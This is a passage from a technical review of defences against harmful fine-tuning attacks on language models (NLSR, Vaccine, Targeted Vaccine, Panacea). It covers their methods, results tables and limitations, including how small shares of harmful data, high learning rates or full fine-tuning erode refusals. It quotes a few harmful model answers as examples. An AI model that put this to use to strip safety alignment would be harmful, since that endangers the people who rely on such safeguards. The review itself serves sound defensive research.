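where r is the layer's rank, with the least similar presumably ranked first, N is the number of layers, and δ controls how much the rank matters. Yi and colleagues set P_L to 0.5 but list no value for δ. With 32 layers and an invented δ of 0.2, NLSR would skip the most damaged layer with probability 0.51 and the least damaged with probability 0.70. Read this way, the formula gives even the worst layer only about an even chance of repair.

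Yi and colleagues justify the ranking by showing that a fixed similarity threshold would give inconsistent results across preference alignment methods. At a threshold of 0.2, a model aligned with ORPO had less than a fifth as many damaged layers as one aligned with KTO. That is a good reason to rank the layers, but it doesn't explain the random draw. Repairing the lowest-ranked half would adapt to the alignment method just as well, and the ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method) don't include that option.

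In the chosen layers, NLSR copies the reference values into the marked positions and keeps the customer's values everywhere else. The printed formula doesn't quite do this. It multiplies the marked entries of B by the marked entries of A, does the same with the unmarked entries, and adds the results. This omits every product of a marked and an unmarked entry, so it would alter even an undamaged layer. The script for this step in Yi and colleagues' released code has "mask_replace" in its name, which suggests that the program simply overwrites the marked entries.

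Copying entry by entry also seems to require the customer's training to start from the same LoRA matrices the provider used for alignment. Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so the entries of a separately trained pair would not correspond to those of the reference model.

### Results across harmful shares, tasks and models

In the main experiments, Yi and colleagues aligned the Llama 3 8B base model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 1,000 SST2 examples. The harmful examples and the classifier that judged the answers both came from BeaverTails. In the paper's tables, "Aligned" means the undefended model.

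| Harmful share | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, NLSR | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.2 | 8.1 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| 5% | 56.6 | 20.4 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 27.6 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| 20% | 72.9 | 30.5 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| 30% | 73.8 | 27.3 | 94.6 | 94.7 |

At a 5% harmful share, the paper's standard setting, NLSR lowered the harmful score by 36.2 percentage points, a 64% reduction, without reducing accuracy. The drop in points was larger when fine-tuning had done more damage, but more answers also remained unsafe, over a quarter of them at shares of 10% and above. Averaged over the five shares, NLSR's harmful score was 22.8, far below that of every other defence in the comparison, including Lisa (49.8) and Safe LoRA (53.1), the only other method that acts after fine-tuning. The comparison did not include Antidote.

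The results on other tasks and models, all with a 5% harmful share, are mostly similar:

| Model and task | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, NLSR | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AGNEWS | 55.7 | 19.7 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 53.2 | 15.4 | 51.0 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B, SST2 | 53.1 | 18.4 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, SST2 | 56.3 | 36.4 | 96.0 | 96.1 |

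Qwen2 is the exception, with more than a third of its answers still unsafe. The method is model-agnostic, as the preprint claims, in the sense that it helped all three models, but it helped Qwen2 only about half as much as the other two.

The higher accuracy on GSM8K is odd, because the reference model had no extra training in arithmetic. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for ten epochs may overfit the model, and moving some weights back towards their earlier values may undo part of that, though the experiments don't test this.

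The safety training, the attack and the judge all relied on BeaverTails or a related dataset, so a test on other requests is especially useful. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, NLSR lowered the harmful score from 50.2 to 19.0 at a 1% harmful share and from 76.1 to 23.3 at 10%. The drop of over 50 points at 10% is larger than any on BeaverTails, so the repair carries over to requests from another source.

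The preprint by Yi and colleagues includes some of the models' answers. When asked how to make a car look like a police car, the undefended model suggested decals, lights and sirens, while the repaired model replied that doing so is illegal. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, the undefended model recommended a collar that gives a mild shock, which the classifier marked as animal abuse. The repaired model began "The scariest way to discipline a pet dog is not to use" aggression, then recommended rewards and praise, an answer that is harmless but hardly fluent. The shock collar example also shows that some answers counted as "harmful" in these scores are fairly mild.

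Since the reference model is safer than the aligned one, NLSR could in principle leave the customer with a model safer than before fine-tuning. The preprint says it can, but the AAAI version drops the statement. Neither version's tables include the aligned model's harmful score before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement restores lost safety and how much adds to it.

### Inconsistent scores for AGNEWS and GSM8K

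The paper reports two different harmful scores for the full method on both AGNEWS and GSM8K. The scores are 19.7 and 15.4 in the main results, but 29.9 and 25.1 in the ablation of the extrapolation step. Both sets appear to use the default settings, with a fifth of the positions marked and P_L at 0.5. All four figures are the same in the preprint and the AAAI version, so review did not resolve the discrepancy.

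Another test in the preprint makes it less likely that an unlucky draw of layers explains the ten-point difference. Yi and colleagues identified the neurons to repair using a model fine-tuned on one task, then repaired a model fine-tuned on another. Whichever task they used for identification, the harmful score stayed between 19.2 and 19.7 on AGNEWS and between 15.1 and 15.4 on GSM8K. If the draw mattered much, these scores should vary more, unless every run used the same random seed.

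The ablation table doesn't list the share of harmful data, so another possible explanation is that the share was above 5%. On SST2, raising it from 5% to 10% increased NLSR's score by 7.2 points. Without clarification from the researchers, it seems safest to read the results as roughly 20 to 30 for AGNEWS and 15 to 25 for GSM8K, both still far below the undefended scores.

The paper also has smaller problems. The SST2 accuracy reported alongside the harmful score of 20.4 is 95.2% in one table and 96.2% in another. ConstrainedSFT, a competing defence, has a harmful score of 95.7 on GSM8K, which looks like an error because it is well above the 80.4 of a model that never had safety training and about twice ConstrainedSFT's own score on AGNEWS.

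### How much the positions and the extrapolation contribute

Yi and colleagues tested whether it matters which positions NLSR copies by replacing its selection method with several others in experiments on SST2 with a 5% harmful share.

| Positions copied from the reference model | Harmful score | Time to run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 56.6 | – |
| Random | 46.1 | – |
| Wanda | 31.4 | 122 |
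| SNIP | 30.1 | 387 |
| SNIP with preference pairs | 31.3 | 680 |
| NLSR's low-rank method | 20.4 | 196 |

Wanda, the score that Antidote uses, is calculated here on safe answers. SNIP estimates how much the model's loss would change if a given weight were removed. All the variants had at least 95.8% accuracy, so the choice of positions made little difference to the customer's task.

Copying values at random positions achieved 29% of NLSR's reduction, and copying at positions chosen by Wanda achieved 70%. The choice of positions therefore matters a good deal, and more clearly than in Antidote's tests, where harmless examples located the weights to delete almost as well as harmful ones. Yi and colleagues attribute the benefit of random copying to the safety neurons that a random selection includes. This is plausible, since a random fifth of the positions should contain about a fifth of the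 important ones. However, the reference model differs from the customer's model throughout, so copying any large set of its values may make the customer's model more likely to refuse.

The three selection methods mark many of the same positions. When each marked 30% of positions, the overlap between any two was above 60%, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Yet the low-rank method's harmful score was about ten points lower than the other two methods' scores. Either the positions on which they disagree matter a lot, or some of the difference is due to chance. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, which would help distinguish these explanations.

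Extrapolation also lowered the harmful score, from 44.4 to 29.9 on AGNEWS and from 41.5 to 25.1 on GSM8K. Without it, NLSR copies values from the ordinary aligned model. If the undefended scores in the main results also apply here, restoring those original values accounts for less than half of NLSR's total improvement, and the rest comes from making them more extreme than they were in the aligned model.

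The method did much worse on a model aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone:

| Alignment method | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, NLSR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3 | 46.6 |
| DPO | 56.6 | 20.4 |
| ORPO | 61.5 | 31.9 |
| KTO | 55.1 | 17.0 |
| SimPO | 56.7 | 19.4 |

Yi and colleagues attribute the poor result to weaker safety capabilities in a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. A simpler explanation may be that the recipe needs a preference-trained model to extrapolate towards, which was missing here. The score of 46.6 is close to NLSR's scores on the other tasks without extrapolation. Li and colleagues' survey describes NLSR as significantly safer than Lisa and several other defences. On this model, however, Lisa had a lower harmful score, 40.7, although its accuracy was only 60.4%.

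Extrapolation matters enough that the comparison with other defences is also somewhat unfair, since they had no access to the safer reference model. A provider could instead give customers that model to fine-tune. *LoX* (2025) does roughly this. It extrapolates the main directions of the safety update before fine-tuning, and its results suggest that this makes the model's safety more robust. If this approach worked as well as NLSR, the provider would not have to repair each customer's model, but Yi and colleagues did not test it.

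### What "training-free" leaves out

Yi and colleagues call NLSR training-free, which is accurate for the repair itself because it needs no gradient updates after the customer's fine-tuning. Locating the positions took a little over three minutes, and a provider could reuse them for every customer, so each job should need little compute.

The reference model, however, depends on two rounds of training. The instructions for the public code list a script for supervised fine-tuning and another for DPO before the extrapolation step. A provider that aligns its own models would do most of this anyway, and its main extra task would be to keep the earlier checkpoint.

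A provider that hosts someone else's model may not have that checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen released the final aligned models but not the supervised models that came before them. The provider would then have to align a base model itself, as Yi and colleagues did. That alignment is likely to be weaker than the developer's. It may have been weaker in Yi and colleagues' tests, where the undefended model scored high even when only 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

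### Other evidence on where safety is located

NLSR assumes that safety depends on a limited set of positions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) support this in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, where "neuron" has its more usual meaning of a unit inside a feed-forward layer. They identified the 20,000 neurons whose activity differed most between a model before and after safety training. While the earlier model wrote its answers, they replaced these neurons' activity with values from the safety-trained model. This reproduced over 90% of the safety improvement in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by changing only 3% to 6% of the neurons.

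Chen and colleagues found that replacing the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect, whereas copying random positions in NLSR produced more than a quarter of the method's improvement. This difference could be because NLSR copies a larger fraction, a fifth of the entries in each chosen layer, or because it copies them from an exaggerated reference model. Chen and colleagues also found that the neurons most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for helpfulness, but that safety and helpfulness need different patterns of activity.

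Knowing which parts of a model make it safe may not be enough to keep it safe. Wei et al. froze the most safety-critical weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and fine-tuned the rest on 50 ordinary Alpaca examples. The attack success rate was 91% whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. A team at NC State classified components differently and reports that freezing certain safety-critical ones does preserve safety, so the result may depend on which components researchers freeze.

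If fine-tuning does create new routes, restoring the old values would not remove those routes. This could explain why NLSR achieves so little without extrapolation and needs exaggerated values to outweigh what the model has learned. In the preprint, simple classifiers trained on a fine-tuned model's internal states could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy at every layer. Fine-tuning seems to leave the model able to recognise harmful requests but weaken the link between recognising and refusing them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifiers could be picking up differences in topic and wording between harmful and harmless requests.

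Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety does not have its own place in the weights. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed five Llama and Qwen models, then examined the part of later fine-tuning updates that lay along them. Keeping only this part preserved more of the gain in mathematical accuracy, and more of the harm, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. When they fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the part along the alignment directions, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness about as fast and reduced accuracy less.

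These results directly challenge methods that filter the fine-tuning update through a safety subspace. They are weaker evidence against NLSR, which selects individual entries and replaces their values, but NLSR shows signs of the same entanglement. Marking more positions made the model safer but less accurate on the customer's task. Repairing only layers 8 to 11 reduced the harmful score more than repairing any other group of layers, but it also substantially reduced accuracy on AGNEWS.

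Layers may also differ in whether they support or suppress refusals, which cosine similarity can't show. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scaled the weights of one layer at a time up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how often the model refused harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill time". In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening some layers increased refusals, strengthening others reduced them, and many layers had little effect. They then trained a small repair on two layers, the one that most increased refusals and the one that most reduced them, and applied it only to requests that looked harmful. On SST2 this lowered the average harmful score from 11.54 to 0.08 with almost no loss of accuracy. Two layers were apparently enough, but the repair required training on 100 safety examples, and the undefended model was already much safer than the one Yi and colleagues repaired.

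## Targeted Vaccine: strengthening the model before fine-tuning

Targeted Vaccine changes the safety training that a model receives before any customer fine-tunes it, so that harmful examples in the customer's data do less damage. It does not repair the model after fine-tuning. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method from Vaccine, one of the earlier defences in the Antidote experiments. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*.

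Researchers compare Targeted Vaccine with repair methods because it addresses the same threat and they evaluate it with the same measures. Targeted Vaccine requires extra computation once, during safety training, while repair methods require it after every customer's fine-tuning job.

### Vaccine: training against a worst-case disturbance

Vaccine is designed to limit the drift in a model's internal representations that accompanies harmful fine-tuning. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) explain this drift algebraically. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to the weights, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, so the layer's hidden state (the list of numbers it passes on) shifts by ΔWx. The provider can't know ΔW before the customer's data arrives, but it can train the model to keep giving safe answers when its hidden states shift.

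For this training, Vaccine uses the shift that would do the most damage for its size:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σᵢ L(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a harmful request, yᵢ a safe answer to it, and w the model's weights. The perturbation ε is a set of numbers added to the hidden states of every layer, and ρ limits its size. L is the usual training loss. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization finds weights that keep the loss low despite it.

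Each training step needs two passes through the model. In the first, the provider runs a batch of safety examples and calculates gₗ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of layer l. This is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would raise the loss fastest. The perturbation for that layer is

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖.

The denominator is the combined norm of the gradients at all L layers, so the whole perturbation has size ρ and layers with larger gradients receive more of it. In the second pass, the provider adds the perturbations, calculates the loss again and updates the weights to reduce it. The perturbations only approximate the worst possible ones, because they are derived by assuming that the loss changes linearly. The finished model does not include them, and the customer fine-tunes it in the ordinary way.

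The direction of the perturbation matters a lot. When Huang and colleagues used random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6, accuracy on SST2 dropped to 69.6%. One gradient-based setting gave a lower harmful score, 46.2, with an accuracy of 92.8%.

Vaccine's benefit was modest. With 10% harmful data on SST2, it lowered the harmful score of Llama 2 7B from 55.2 to 48.2, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%. The second pass roughly doubled the time per training step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

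### Selecting layers by their gradients

Targeted Vaccine began with a test of whether every layer needs perturbing. Liu and colleagues perturbed only the first few of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, then gradually increased the number. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.60, with about 20 layers perturbed, and rose to 23.75 with all 32. Perturbing the last layers apparently made the defence worse.

They then measured the gradient at each layer on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its norm was relatively small in the last ten layers, where perturbation had not helped. They concluded that they could use this norm to choose which layers to perturb, instead of searching through every combination.

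The provider gives each layer a score, sₗ, equal to the norm of its gradient on a batch of harmful examples. The layer's probability of selection in a single draw is its share of the total:

pₗ = sₗ / (s₁ + … + s_L).

At each training step, Targeted Vaccine samples eight layers according to these probabilities. It perturbs and trains only those layers and freezes the rest. The provider recalculates the probabilities every 200 steps, which in the default setup is once per pass through the safety data. The harmful examples affect only which layers are selected, and the model never trains on their answers.

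An invented model has four layers whose gradient norms on harmful data are 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. The last column assumes that each step selects two different layers.

| Layer | Gradient norm | Probability in a single draw | Probability of being one of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Layer 4 is still perturbed in almost a quarter of the steps, so the method perturbs layers rated unimportant less often but does not exclude them. Drawing several layers at once also narrows the differences between layers. Layer 1 is four times as likely as layer 4 to be chosen when one layer is drawn, but only about three times as likely when two are drawn.

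Suppose a step selects layers 1 and 3, and a batch of safe answers then gives gradient norms of 3 and 4 at these layers. The combined norm is 5. With the default ρ = 3, the perturbations have sizes 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 and 3 × 4/5 = 2.4. Targeted Vaccine therefore uses the gradient on harmful answers to set how often it perturbs a layer and the gradient on safe answers to set how strongly.

### Results at a low learning rate

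In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, and used 200 harmful examples to select layers. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 1,000 SST2 examples for 20 epochs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They compared Targeted Vaccine with defences including RepNoise and TAR, both of which act before fine-tuning. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on harmful data, and adjusts the weights so that the model stays safe afterwards.

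| | Undefended | RepNoise | Vaccine | TAR | Targeted Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, no harmful data | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5% harmful | 14.4 | 13.0 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| 10% harmful | 30.9 | 26.6 | 23.8 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| 20% harmful | 71.9 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 35.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% harmful | 79.2 | 63.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 48.3 |
| Average harmful score | 39.5 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 19.8 |
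| Average accuracy | 94.4 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| Memory for alignment (GB) | 33.8 | 45.3 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 23.5 |

Targeted Vaccine halved the undefended model's average harmful score and did better than Vaccine at every nonzero share of harmful fine-tuning data. The protection weakened as that share rose, and at 40% nearly half the answers were unsafe. A provider could probably spot that much harmful data by other means, but 20% still produced a score of 30.3.

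The undefended model had a harmful score of only 1.0 when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, so the aligned model must have refused reliably. This makes the test more realistic than the Antidote experiments, where about half the answers were probably unsafe before fine-tuning. But for customers with harmless data, Targeted Vaccine lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 91.4% and barely changed the harmful score.

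Results on other tasks and models, all with 10% harmful data, varied more:

| Model and task | Harmful score, undefended | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Targeted Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AGNEWS | 34.1 | 27.5 | 9.6 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 69.7 | 34.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SST2 | 68.3 | 34.1 | 25.6 | 94.4 | 90.2 |
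| Vicuna 7B, SST2 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, SST2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 93.0 | 92.8 |

The largest improvement was on GSM8K, where the harmful score fell by almost 52 points. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 points, a fifth of the undefended model's accuracy. Vaccine had the same accuracy of 14.0%, so selecting layers improved safety without recovering the lost accuracy. The Vicuna and Qwen2 results are weak evidence about layer selection, because fine-tuning had done too little damage for the two methods to differ much.

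As in the NLSR tests, the classifier marked some fairly mild answers as harmful, such as suggestions for making someone think their house is haunted.

*TamperBench* (2026), an outside team's toolkit for testing how well safety training survives tampering, reproduced the basic result with its own version of Targeted Vaccine. With 10% harmful data on Llama 2 7B, this version had a harmful score of 7% and an accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 14.97% and 92.4% in the preprint. The method worked better than the preprint reported, but the eight-point gap in harmful score also shows how much these scores can vary between implementations.

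### How much the layer selection contributes

The preprint's evidence for perturbing fewer layers is stronger than its evidence for choosing them by gradient norm. Perturbing roughly the first 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.60, slightly below the finished method's 14.97. A provider that knew where to set a fixed cut-off could apparently get the same safety that way. The preprint does not compare gradient-norm selection with choosing eight layers at random, which would be the natural test.

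Liu and colleagues also plot the gradient norms for harmful data alone. Layers with large norms might be just as important for ordinary text.

Targeted Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine is unlikely to come from a stronger perturbation. The preprint used ρ = 2 for Vaccine, spread over 32 layers, and ρ = 3 for Targeted Vaccine, concentrated on eight. If the gradients were equal, each selected layer would receive a perturbation three times as large. But in another test, Targeted Vaccine still scored 14.8 at ρ = 1, where the perturbation per layer would match Vaccine's.

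That test also shows how noisy the results are:

| Perturbation size ρ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 14.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 10.6 | 16.6 |

The method gives no clear reason for the score to rise by five points between 3 and 4 and then fall by nine. Chance differences between training runs seem a likelier cause, and the preprint reports no repeated runs. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that Vaccine's perturbation size needs careful tuning, but such erratic results give a provider little guidance for choosing it. Targeted Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine is more trustworthy than any single figure, because it appears at every share of harmful data above zero and on all three tasks with Llama 2 7B.

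The number of layers has a clearer effect. Selecting five layers gave a harmful score of 20.4, while selecting eight to 17 gave scores between 14.2 and 15.8. Memory use rose from 21.0 GB with five layers to 30.0 GB with 17. Eight layers, at 23.5 GB, is about the most that fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

Liu and colleagues present this memory saving as a main advantage, and they attribute Vaccine's high memory use partly to its perturbations. But Vaccine needed only half a gigabyte more than ordinary alignment, so nearly all the saving must come from training eight layers at a time. Ordinary alignment could save memory in the same way. A provider will also often need a GPU with more memory for the customer's fine-tuning anyway. In later experiments by the same lead author, with different settings, fine-tuning on GSM8K used 45.8 GB, compared with 28.1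 GB for ordinary alignment.

### One cost for all customers

The preprint's main argument for acting before fine-tuning is that the provider does the extra computation only once, whereas a repair adds computation to every job. The size of this advantage depends on how much computation the repair needs. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, found that safety training on 11,604 examples took 3.01 hours with ordinary alignment, 6.02 with Vaccine and 7.27 with Targeted Vaccine. Selecting layers therefore saved no time over Vaccine, although it did save memory.

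Targeted Vaccine therefore added about 4.3 hours. Antidote took 0.04 hours per customer, so a provider would have to serve over 100 customers before Targeted Vaccine took less time overall. This estimate is rough because the timings come from different GPUs, and the provider would have to repeat the one-time work for each new base model. A large service would clearly save time with Targeted Vaccine, but only a little per job, because Antidote is already fast. The case for doing the work once is stronger when the alternative is a method that retrains every customer's model.

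Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* that hardening a model in advance leaves the fine-tuning service itself unchanged. Their objection that repair requires the provider to know which model or examples were compromised is weaker. It doesn't apply to Antidote or NLSR, which a provider can run on every fine-tuned model without inspecting the customer's file.

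*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes protection applied before fine-tuning as static, so it may not withstand many training steps or a high learning rate. A provider using Targeted Vaccine must choose the level of protection before seeing any customer's data, whereas one using Antidote can measure the damage to a particular model and delete more weights if necessary. Targeted Vaccine also cannot help models that customers have already fine-tuned.

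### Higher learning rates and missing comparisons

The preprint never tests Targeted Vaccine at a learning rate above 10⁻⁵. Its appendix varies the number of harmful examples used to select layers, how often the provider recalculates the probabilities, and the perturbation size, but not the customer's training settings. This is a serious gap because Vaccine gave almost no protection at 10⁻⁵ or above in the Antidote experiments on GSM8K.

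The *Pharmacist* experiments partly fill that gap. Liu and colleagues combined Pharmacist, a method for choosing safety examples, with several defences, including Targeted Vaccine. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, apparently at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the earlier rate. The table gives the harmful scores.

| Safety examples used for alignment | Undefended | Vaccine | Targeted Vaccine |
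|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 54.6 |
| 5,000 at random | 65.1 | 57.3 | 52.4 |
| 5,000 chosen by Pharmacist | 61.3 | 53.8 | 51.3 |
| 5,000 least similar to the customer's data | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.2 |

Targeted Vaccine lowered the harmful score by 2 to 13 points here, compared with 52 points in the preprint. More than half the answers were still unsafe. With the full set of safety examples, it did slightly worse than Vaccine. When asked about joining a street gang, one of these models advised the user to be ready to commit "a crime or two" to prove loyalty.

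The learning rate may not be the main reason for the weaker results. Liu and colleagues also changed the safety examples, and the new ones produced a poorly aligned model. After fine-tuning on GSM8K with no harmful data, the undefended model already scored 57.5. With a refusal dataset closer to the one in the preprint, it scored 2.3, but they did not test Targeted Vaccine on that dataset. The effect of a high learning rate on a well-aligned model is therefore unknown.

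The choice of safety examples made more difference than the choice of defence. Targeted Vaccine scored 76.2 when it used the examples least similar to the customer's data, a strategy based on the similarity study by Hsiung and colleagues. That is 11 points worse than an undefended model aligned on a random selection. Perturbation during safety training can evidently do little if the model learns refusals badly from the examples. Huang and colleagues suggest in their survey of attacks and defences that training only on safe answers, as both versions of Vaccine do, may not be enough for strong alignment.

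All the preprint's tests also used LoRA, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead fine-tuned every weight of a small Qwen model on harmful data. Vaccine had a higher attack success rate than ordinary alignment in eight of nine tests and tied in the ninth. The paper did not test Targeted Vaccine. Full fine-tuning attacks matter most for open-weight models, because a provider that controls the training can require LoRA.

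The preprint compares Targeted Vaccine only with methods that act during safety training, although it cites both Antidote and Safe LoRA, which are applied after fine-tuning. It also doesn't test Targeted Vaccine together with a repair, which a provider could easily try because the two act at different times. Adding Vaccine before Antidote helped only slightly, but Targeted Vaccine might help more.

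## Panacea: adding an optimised perturbation after fine-tuning

Panacea is meant to restore refusals by adding a small change, called a perturbation, to a fine-tuned model's weights. The provider calculates the perturbation during the customer's fine-tuning and adds it at the end. *Panacea* appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and its co-authors include Tiansheng Huang, who led the work on Antidote. The detailed results here come from a January 2025 preprint by Yibo Wang and colleagues, and some figures may differ in the conference version.

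### Random noise lowers the harmful score

Wang and colleagues first tried a crude repair. They fine-tuned a model on data that was 10% harmful, then added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to its weights at intensities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

The first three noise levels lowered the harmful score, and stronger noise lowered it more, but task accuracy also dropped significantly. The preprint charts these results without listing the values, but under its default settings the undefended model had a harmful score of 45.8 and an accuracy of 16.2% on GSM8K. At a noise level of 0.1, the model broke down, with a harmful score above 80 and an accuracy of 0.7%.

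It seems odd that a model too damaged to do arithmetic would give more harmful answers than before, and the judge may be mislabelling its output. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which also trains and tests models on BeaverTails, warns that its classifier can flag repeated or disfluent text as harmful. If the judge made the same mistake here, the lower harmfulness scores at moderate noise are probably not the result of it marking gibberish as safe.

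Wang and colleagues also found that noise raised the model's loss on harmful answers. But random noise raises the loss on nearly everything a model has learned, including the customer's task, so they looked for a perturbation that would raise the loss on harmful answers without worsening performance on the task.

### The objective and the update steps

The provider needs a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, as Antidote does. Panacea uses them to solve this problem:

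max over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of λ(h(w + ε) − h(w)) − g(w).

Here w is the model's weights, and ε is the perturbation, which has one number for each weight. ρ is the maximum length of ε. h is the loss on the provider's harmful examples, and g is the loss on the customer's data, which may itself contain harmful examples. λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that most increases the harmful loss. The outer optimisation finds weights that perform well on the customer's task and on which the perturbation has a large effect. Vaccine, by contrast, perturbs hidden states only during training.

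As in Vaccine, the inner problem's approximate solution is a step of length ρ along the gradient, here the gradient ∇h(w) of the harmful loss with respect to the weights:

ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖.

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Calculate ∇g(w) on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Calculate ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful examples, and scale it to length ρ to get ε.
3. Add ε to the weights temporarily and calculate the harmful gradient again, giving ∇h(w + ε).
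4. Update the original weights, with learning rate η, to w + η[λ(∇h(w + ε) − ∇h(w)) − ∇g(w)].

After the last step, the provider adds the most recent ε to the weights and keeps it there.

In an invented example, a model has two weights and a harmful gradient of (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so with ρ = 1 the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). We also assume that the harmful gradient at the perturbed point is (5, 4), a difference of (2, 0), and that the gradient on the customer's data is (1, −2). With λ = 0.001, the preprint's default, the update direction is (0.002 − 1, 0 + 2), or (−0.998, 2). Ordinary fine-tuning would use (−1, 2), so the extra term hardly changes this step.

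The objective rewards a large increase in the harmful loss, not a high harmful loss. The model can therefore learn harmful answers as readily as before, as long as the perturbation disrupts them after fine-tuning.

### Results on different harmful shares, tasks and models

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with rank-32 LoRA on 1,000 GSM8K examples for 20 epochs, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Panacea used 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. The harmful examples in the customer's data also came from BeaverTails, but the two sets did not overlap.

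| Harmful share | Harmful score, undefended | Vaccine | Panacea | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 15.0 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| 10% | 45.8 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| 15% | 56.2 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 15.4 | 17.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.2 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| 25% | 69.4 | 65.9 | 46.3 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

Panacea lowered the average harmful score from 45.2 to 23.7. The abstract reports this as a reduction of "up-to 21.5%", which is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 48%. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model solved only a sixth of the problems, so there was little room for accuracy to fall.

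The other tests used a 10% harmful share:

| Model and task | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Panacea | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, SST2 | 55.5 | 32.2 | 94.0 | 92.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, AGNEWS | 54.3 | 44.5 | 83.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlpacaEval | 23.1 | 18.7 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 37.8 | 10.7 | 50.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 12.5 | 5.2 | 65.6 | 65.4 |

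Gemma 2 gives the best result, a 72% reduction with no loss of accuracy. AGNEWS gives the weakest tradeoff, since the repaired model lost 2.4 points of accuracy and still answered nearly half the harmful requests unsafely. The higher accuracy on AlpacaEval means little because all the AlpacaEval percentages in the preprint fit a test of 104 answers, so the gain amounts to two answers.

In one example, the prompt asked what would ruin the paint on a neighbour's car. The undefended model suggested throwing paint or a rock at it. The repaired model replied that it could not give advice on damaging someone's property and recommended talking to the neighbour. The refusal is fluent, so at least here the perturbation did more than garble a harmful answer.

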